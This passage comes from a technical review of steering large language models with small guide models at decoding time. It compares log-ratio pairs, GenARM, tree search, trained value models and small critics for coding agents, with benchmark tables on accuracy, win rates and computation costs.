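| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 32.5% | 33.8% |

On tokens alone, the log-ratio hardly helped, changing the win rate by between −0.9 and +1.5 points across these four models and another four tests with a newly trained pair. The trained value ranked chunks better than the log-ratio in all eight tests. In the four shown here, it had the advantage of a newer reward model built on Llama 3. But in the other four, both kinds of guide started from Llama 2 7B and used the same preference dataset, and the trained value still led by 1.0 to 4.0 points.

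The paper has no theoretical explanation for this. One possibility is that a log-ratio adds up an error from every token, which makes comparisons between long partial answers noisy, while a trained value model makes a single prediction from the whole text.

The combination beat the trained value alone in five of the eight tests and lost by 1.6 points on Mixtral with the newly trained pair. It also requires three guide models instead of one. The researchers conclude that chunk search without the token adjustment may be more efficient.

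Applying the trained value to individual tokens was even worse. It made almost no difference to the Llama models and lowered the average reward of Mistral's answers from 2.05 to −8.01. Trained values did work well on tokens in VAS and Q♯, perhaps because those guides learned from the base model's own samples.

### GenARM's single guide

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use one small language model instead of a pair. The reward of an answer is the log-probability that the guide gives it, which is a sum over tokens:

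reward(y) = Σ ln guide(token | prefix).

Training raises this sum for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. To choose a token, the sampler multiplies the two models' probabilities:

steered(token | prefix) ∝ base(token | prefix) · guide(token | prefix)^β.

The guide produces probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once, so it needs only one pass per token, whereas a typical value model has to read 20 candidates. Generating 128 tokens with a seven-billion-parameter base model and a guide of the same size took 7.3 seconds, while a method that samples a short continuation for each candidate token took 131 seconds.

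Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward. Dividing exp(reward) by its sum over all answers to a prompt gives a probability distribution, and the division only shifts every reward for that prompt by the same amount. But the theorem is about finished answers, and the rule for tokens does not follow from it.

Suppose the base model and the guide each give tokens A and B a probability of 0.5. The base model then always writes one ending after A and another after B, and the guide gives these endings probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. At β = 1, the exact solution for this reward gives B a probability of 0.9, but the token rule gives it only 0.5 because it doesn't account for the endings. Xu and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which a guide trained on preferences learns scores that already account for later tokens. But like the log-ratio, those scores would not describe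 how the large model continues.

Another drawback of using one model instead of two is that a language model's probabilities mostly reflect how common a piece of text is. With two models, dividing by the untuned model's probabilities removes this effect. Suppose a small model gives an ordinary word a probability of 20% and a rare technical term 0.2%, both before and after tuning. The pair's ratio is 1 for each word, so it doesn't change the large model's choice between them. A single guide with those probabilities favours the ordinary word by a hundred to one, even if the technical term fits the context better. Preference training can correct some of this bias, which the guide has because it starts out as an ordinary language model.

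### GenARM compared with direct tuning

The main GenARM experiment used Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter guide and used it with all three. Tulu's developers had also released a version of each model tuned with DPO on the same preference dataset, so the experiment allows an unusually direct comparison between guiding a large model and retraining it. The AlpacaEval 2 results depend somewhat on the opponent model.

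| Base model | Win rate against Tulu 2 7B | Direct comparison with the DPO model | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Higher than DPO | GenARM wins | Matches DPO |
| 13B | Almost matches DPO | GenARM wins | Matches DPO |
| 70B | Over 70% of DPO's gain | GenARM loses slightly | 50% to 60% of DPO's gain |

The guide was therefore about as good as direct tuning up to 13 billion parameters and recovered between half and three-quarters of the benefit at 70 billion. The small model's preferences may become less suitable as the base model grows, but the evidence is only suggestive because it covers three sizes and one guide. In another experiment, on 300 dialogue prompts with a seven-billion-parameter base model, the guide also nearly tied with DPO (48% wins, 45% losses and 7% ties).

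GenARM beat best-of-16 with a seven-billion-parameter reward model in every direct comparison, but best-of-16 had the higher length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, higher even than that of the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its short answers, which the length correction favours. GenARM's seven-billion-parameter guide adds only 10% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model, while best-of-16 multiplies it by more than 16.

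Several GenARM guides can steer a model together, each with an adjustable weight. Xu and colleagues used one guide for helpfulness and one for harmlessness to steer a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model. *UniARM* (2026) aims to combine such preferences in a single guide.

### Adding tree search

Chunk-level beam search permanently discards any partial answer that falls out of the top W. W2S-AlignTree keeps the discarded ones in a tree, so the search can return to them:

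1. The program moves down the tree to a promising partial answer. It favours high log-ratios, branches it has seldom visited, and places where the base model is uncertain.
2. The base model extends that answer with several new chunks, each starting with a different likely token.
3. The small pair scores each new partial answer by its log-ratio.
4. Each earlier point on the path takes the best score found below it.
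5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program collects finished answers from the best branches and returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

Step 4 takes the maximum score, whereas the usual form of this algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, averages the scores. Taking the maximum makes sense because the program needs only one good answer and has no opponent to block it. On film reviews with Llama 3 8B, averaging instead lowered the reward from 4.80 to 3.29.

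With the GPT-2 pair, tree search raised Llama 3 8B's summary score from 1.57 without guidance to 2.19, while chunk-level beam search raised it to 1.89. Tree search also didn't lower the scores of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, as beam search did. On film reviews, tree search scored slightly below direct DPO tuning for four of five base models and slightly above it for the fifth. The comparison with beam search somewhat favors tree search, because Ding and colleagues tried several settings for tree search and only one for beam search.

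For general instructions, they used Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version as the pair. This begins to answer whether the untuned model can be one that has only been pretrained, a question Zhou, Liu and colleagues left open. The scores below come from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model.

| Base model | Unguided | Beam search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −9.15 | −9.53 | −7.56 |
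| Tulu 2 7B | −6.48 | −8.04 | −4.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −3.05 | −2.21 | −1.02 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −3.45 | −1.44 | −1.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.62 | 1.43 | 1.01 |

Tree search improved all five of these models and three others in the test. Beam search was better for the two models in the last rows, both instruction-tuned, so the more elaborate tree search is not always worth using.

The paper underestimates the compute needed for chunks longer than one token. It counts one pass of the large model per round, but the large model has to generate several chunks, and each token in a chunk requires another pass.

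### Comparison with a trained value model

The table compares these guides with a value model that scores 20 candidate tokens at each step. The computation figures are for a 70-billion-parameter base model and guides of one billion parameters each.

| | Trained value model | Log-ratio of a pair | GenARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Scored samples, ideally from the base model | Preference pairs, or none if a public pair exists | Preference pairs |
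| Guide readings per token | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Added computation | 29% | 3% | 1.4% |
| Different vocabulary | Possible, with conversion | Only when scoring chunks | Not directly |
| Whose continuations the score describes | The base model's, if it supplied the samples | The untuned small model's | No particular model's |

A pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned, is the easiest guide to set up because public model families often include both. The same pair can steer many base models without new samples. It can also run at the same time as the base model because it does not need a list of candidate tokens first. However, the vocabulary restriction seriously limits token-level steering, and it kept Zhou, Liu and colleagues from testing emulated fine-tuning on Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

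A developer can train a value model on any score, while a public pair of models offers only the preferences its developers chose. Trained value models also did better in the one direct comparison on chunks. A pair loses its computational advantage when scoring chunks, because two models must read each candidate instead of one.

### When the large model is already good at the task

A log-ratio measures how tuning changed the small model, regardless of whether the large model needs the same change. Suppose tuning raised the small model's chance of opening politely from 20% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by six. The same factor would move a large model that already opens politely 90% of the time to 98%. The gain is small, and the guide also transfers the other effects of tuning, such as more frequent stock phrases. In chunk search, nearly all the candidates would already be polite, so the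 choice among them would depend mostly on these side effects and on errors.

When Ding and colleagues replaced the one-billion-parameter pair with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 pair, tree search lowered Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score from 1.45 to 1.14 on one reward model and from 1.12 to 1.04 on UltraRM. The 0.08 drop on UltraRM means little, since the unguided model's UltraRM score differed by 0.5 between the two sets of tests.

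In *TARo*, Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses with GenARM's method. They trained guides to prefer correct steps in maths solutions, then gave the guide and the base model equal weight at every token. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Base model and guide | Task | Guide alone | Base alone | GenARM | Learned weight |
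|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8B guide | MATH | 47.2% | 32.0% | 49.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8B guide | AlpacaEval | 2.8% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 0.5B guide | MATH | 24.2% | 60.8% | 56.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 0.5B guide | AlpacaEval | 4.5% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 21.6% |

GenARM helped only on maths with Llama, the one case where the guide was better than the base model. Everywhere else, the combined score fell between the two models' own scores. A single guide is more likely than a pair to lower the base model's score, because it has no untuned model to cancel out its general weaknesses.

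The last column shows results for Rai and colleagues' remedy, a small network that sets the guide's weight separately for each token. With this network, the guide raised Qwen's maths score by four points instead of lowering it, so the weak guide did contain something useful. But on AlpacaEval, Qwen still scored 12 points lower than it did without a guide.

Small pairs look more promising when tuning has taught the small model something that the large model does not yet do. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write long chains of reasoning, along with its original version, to steer a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that normally reasons briefly. Performance rose 21.5% relative to the unguided model, and 24.2% when the small model received further preference training. *RAST* (2025) applies the same idea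 with a small model tuned by reinforcement learning, and *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) extends it to flow-matching models, which generate data by gradually transforming noise. Before using a pair, a developer can compare the unguided large model with the tuned small one on the intended task to check whether the small model does better. A small model that scores lower may still help, as the AlpacaEval results with Zephyr and Tulu show, but the developer then has to test the steered model on other tasks too.

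## How small a guide can be, and how much it helps

Guides with about one billion parameters, trained on the base model's own samples, have improved base models with up to 70 billion. The gains vary a lot. One such guide raised GPT-3.5's success rate on a narrow tool-use task by 22 percentage points, while another raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition maths by less than three points. Few experiments compare guides of different sizes on the same task, and in most of those the larger guide does slightly better.

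### From seven billion parameters to one

Han and colleagues' main VAS experiments used seven-billion-parameter guides on Llama models of the same size, with GPT-4 as the judge. On summaries, averaged over three measures of quality, the guided model beat the unguided one 75% of the time, a PPO-trained one 60% of the time, and best-of-128 49% of the time, which is roughly a tie. In chat, it beat a DPO-trained model 55% of the time and again roughly tied with best-of-128.

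With the chat guide, the model scored higher than the DPO model on two other tasks. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, the unguided model scored 3.38, the DPO model 3.91 and the guided model 4.29. On medical exam questions, guidance lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 31.1%, while DPO lowered it to 25.9%.

In the same chat test, the one-billion-parameter Pythia guide had a 68% win rate over the unguided model, lower than the seven-billion-parameter guide's. But guidance with the small model needs less than a fifth of the total computation, so the lower win rate may be worth accepting.

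The drop probably overstates the effect of size. Pythia is an older model family, trained on about 300 billion tokens compared with two trillion for Llama 2, and it uses a different tokenizer. A one-billion-parameter Llama 2 would have made a cleaner comparison, but Meta never released one.

### Tool use with GPT-3.5

Han and colleagues' home-search experiment with GPT-3.5 also used a one-billion-parameter Pythia guide. GPT-3.5 had to turn a request for a home into a series of calls to a search tool, such as setting the location and then the maximum price. At each step, the program chose the token with the highest combined score from the five most likely tokens.

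| Prompt | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the tool | 17.4% | 27.9% |
| Description and one worked example | 62.8% | 84.5% |

The guide removed 13% of the failures when the prompt had no example and 58% when it had one. A likely reason is that the guide can only choose among tokens that already have a high probability under GPT-3.5, and the example makes the right calls probable.

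This task suits a small guide because the answers are short and follow strict rules, such as putting the location before any other criterion. A small model can therefore learn to recognise many of the mistakes. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size, so the result does not establish how large a base model a one-billion-parameter guide can steer.

### Guides for 70-billion-parameter models

The most direct evidence on large base models comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used Q♯ guides with one billion and three billion parameters on 500 MATH problems.

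| | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, unguided | 45.6% | 60.6% |
| One answer, 1B guide | 46.4% | 63.1% |
| One answer, 3B guide | 46.7% | 64.1% |
| Majority of eight, unguided | 55.6% | 69.0% |
| Majority of eight, 1B guide | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| Majority of eight, 3B guide | 55.3% | 72.7% |

A guide with one-seventieth of the base model's parameters can therefore help, at least with Llama 3.1. With Llama 3, the gain from the small guide was about four problems in 500, and accuracy under majority voting fell by one or two problems, which may be chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that guidance made answers to hard problems more varied, which helped single answers, but made correct answers to easier problems less consistent.

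On the eight-billion-parameter versions of the same models, the one-billion-parameter guide raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Llama 3 and 2.8 for Llama 3.1. At 70 billion parameters, the gains were smaller, at 0.8 and 2.5 points, but each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences could easily be noise. As a share of the base model's errors, the gain fell from 2.3% to 1.5% for Llama 3 but rose from 5% to 6% for Llama 3.1. These results are compatible with gains that shrink as the base model grows or stay about the same.

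Tripling the guide's size added 0.3 points for Llama 3 and 1.0 for Llama 3.1. With 20 candidates per token, it also raised the extra computation from 29% to 86% of plain decoding. For Llama 3, the KL divergence rose from 3.1 to 5.2, a large increase for a 0.3-point gain.

### Why a gain might be small

Llama 3 70B gained only 0.8 points with a guide, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.8 with one of the same size. A lack of room to improve does not explain the weaker result. The two models have similar unguided accuracy (45.6% and 43.9%), and majority voting raises both to between 55% and 57%, so both can solve many problems that a single answer misses. The size of the base model does not explain the difference either, since Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.5 points.

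The guides may suit Llama 3.1 better because they started from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which Meta trained partly on the outputs of Llama 3.1 models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the guide helped Llama 3 8B far more than Llama 3.1 8B on the easier GSM8K problems. A developer can measure the room for improvement by sampling many answers to each problem and counting the problems with at least one correct answer.

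Another possibility is that the guide often ranks continuations wrongly. In the earlier example of two equally likely tokens with success rates of 90% and 50%, the unguided model succeeds 70% of the time. A guide that picks the better continuation 60% of the time raises this to 74%, and one that is right 75% of the time raises it to 80%, half of the possible gain. To test for this, a developer can train a larger guide on the same samples, as Zhou and colleagues did. They gained little from using three billion parameters, which suggests that size was not the main limit, though a much larger guide might still do better.

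The guide may also have had too few examples. In Han and colleagues' data experiment, reward was still rising at 96,000 samples. Q♯'s training procedure may make the shortage worse for strong base models, because it discards every question whose 16 sampled answers are all correct. A question that the base model solves 95% of the time has a 44% chance of being discarded. A better base model may therefore leave the guide with less training data, unless the developer adds harder questions. Training the same guide on more questions would show how much the shortage matters.

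Finally, the reward itself may be weak. This is not a concern for maths problems with checkable answers, but Han and colleagues' chat guides learned from a reward model with fewer than half a billion parameters, and even a perfect guide would reproduce that model's mistakes. VAS tied with best-of-128, which used the same reward, as we would expect if the reward was limiting both. A developer can test this by training a guide with a better reward model and seeing whether an independent judge prefers the results.

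### Is judging easier than writing?

Zhou and colleagues also justify small guides by arguing that judging is often easier than writing. The chat results support this for tone and general quality, since a reward model less than a tenth of the base model's size was enough to improve its answers. In maths, *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) compared reward models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters as judges of partial solutions. The larger model was consistently better, but the smaller one gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than majority voting.

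The argument is weaker for long tasks, because the judge has to foresee what will happen after each choice. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TMAX-9B, a nine-billion-parameter agent that completes tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. At each step, the agent proposed eight commands and a judge chose which one to run. Only the judge and how it compared the commands changed between experiments.

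| Judge | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, choosing from a list | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements, comparing pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing from a list | 68.0% |

TMAX-9B wrote all the commands, so the agent had room to improve by at least 18 points. The weaker judges missed most of those points, and the trained judge recovered about 40% of them. The trained judge's lead over the untrained judge is uncertain because it amounts to seven successes in 294 attempts (98 tasks with three attempts each).

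Offering a weak judge more commands hardly helped. Increasing the number of commands from four to eight added 1.7 points when TMAX-9B chose among them and 3.4 points when GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Kang and colleagues found that the trained judge agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's top choice 68% of the time in the first four turns of a task but only 54% in turns 17 to 32. About two-thirds of its clear errors were about what a command would do or whether it would run. Predicting this requires much of the knowledge needed to write a good command, so judging a command is not obviously easier than writing one in these cases.

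Even strong models can struggle to tell good attempts from bad ones. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined the scores GPT-5.6 Luna gave to 180 recorded attempts at 36 terminal tasks. Each task had both successful and failed attempts, yet 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Scores this close can still be in the right order, but small errors are enough to reverse them.

These scores came from the method in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). That paper found that finer scoring scales, repeated scoring and separate criteria make a judge more accurate, and that a more accurate judge improves best-of-N results on long tasks. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also found that its agent's remaining room for improvement was in choosing between attempts rather than in the attempts themselves.

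### Small critics and larger agents

Larger agents still benefit if the judge is good enough. Bhandari and colleagues used strong models as judges to choose among eight proposed actions at every turn. Success on terminal tasks rose from 47.5% to 55.2% for a 35-billion-parameter agent and from 73.3% to 76.7% for a 375-billion-parameter one. The larger agent gained less than half as many points, but the judges removed similar shares of the two agents' failures (15% and 13%), so most of the difference would come from the larger agent having less room to improve. However, these judges were stronger than the agents.

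*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) paired small critic models, with four and eight billion parameters, with larger coding agents. The critic writes the agent a few sentences of advice every five or ten steps. The critics learned from advice written by Claude Opus 4.6, so they are not value models trained on the agent's results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the best small critic for each of six frozen agents raised that agent's success rate by 5.6 to 16 percentage points.

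With the same training, the eight-billion-parameter critic improved all six agents more than the four-billion-parameter one did, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. A second stage of training improved the smaller critic's results by 0.6 to 5.0 points, so it helped about as much as doubling the size. Both critics were far behind their teacher, Opus 4.6, which raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B from 8.8% to 26.8%. The best small critic raised it to 14.4%, about a third of that gain.

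Some of the largest gains may come largely from getting the agent to finish, rather than from judging code. GLM-4.7-Flash, which gained 16 points, submitted a solution in 36% of its attempts without a critic and in 83% with one. The system also reminded the agent to submit when it was running out of steps.

The judges and critics in these 2026 experiments are all language models that produce text. Nobody seems to have published the more direct test of training a value model of about one billion parameters on samples from a current large reasoning model and then using it to steer that model. Value-Guided Search (2025) comes closest, but its base models were much smaller.

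### More samples instead of a guide

Whether guidance is a good use of computation depends on the size of the base model. The table compares guidance with a vote among eight unguided answers, using Zhou and colleagues' MATH results for Llama 3.1. It expresses the extra computation as a multiple of the computation needed to generate one unguided answer. Each guide scores 20 candidates per token.

| Base model | Method | Extra computation | Gain |
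|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | One answer, 1B guide | 2.5 answers | 2.8 points |
| 8B | Vote among eight | 7 answers | 13.1 points |
| 70B | One answer, 1B guide | 0.3 answers | 2.5 points |
| 70B | Vote among eight | 7 answers | 8.4 points |

Voting gains more accuracy per unit of computation than guiding does for the 8B model. For the 70B model, the guide is a good first step because it takes less than a third of the computation of one more sample. Guiding all eight of the 70B model's answers also raised the vote's accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5%, for about as much computation as two more unguided answers. With Llama 3 70B, though, this extra computation would have gained nothing.

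A guide can also score finished answers without steering them. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, using the guide's scores to weight the votes of eight unguided answers raised accuracy from 57.0% to 59.2%. Steering the answers and counting their votes equally gave 60.1%, and combining steering with weighting gave 60.6%. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, weighting alone did slightly better than steering alone (88.5% against 88.1%). Scoring eight finished answers adds about 13% to the computation, while steering them adds 250%, so scoring is the better method to try first with a base model this small.

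Zhou and colleagues note that the guided 8B model with voting nearly matches a single answer from the unguided 70B model (60.1% against 60.6%) and suggest it as an option for people with limited resources. It needs much less memory, but its eight guided answers take about three times as much computation as one answer from the 70B model.

For agents, the alternative is to run the whole task several times and keep the best attempt. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, using value models trained on agents' attempts.

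| Agent | Unguided | Choosing each action | Choosing among five attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen 72B | 22.8% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 29.2% | 34.0% | 40.0% |

The approaches again complement each other. Guiding individual actions has a practical advantage because five complete attempts need five copies of the working environment, and Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent on a user's own computer has only one. Kang and colleagues found that choosing actions, then making one fresh attempt informed by a summary of the first, worked better than choosing among seven complete attempts and had less than half the estimated token cost.

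### Prompts and light tuning

A better prompt can help far more than a guide. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, one worked example raised the success rate by 45 points, while the guide alone raised it by 10.5 and needed 8,000 training responses. With the example in the prompt, the guide added another 22 points. Developers should therefore improve the prompt first and then collect training samples with it, since a different prompt changes how the base model continues.

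The comparison with light tuning is less complete. Han and colleagues trained their PPO and DPO models with low-rank adapters. VAS beat both with a seven-billion-parameter guide, but Han and colleagues did not report how the one-billion-parameter guide compared. GenARM's seven-billion-parameter guide recovered only part of DPO's benefit on a 70-billion-parameter model.

Zhou and colleagues compared guides with retrained models only on the star-graph puzzle, not on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answers, so using it to tune the 70-billion-parameter models with low-rank adapters might have gained more than the 0.8 to 3.5 points that the guides did. The adapters would also add almost nothing to the computation for each answer. However, training them requires the base model's weights, which users of a commercial API do not have.
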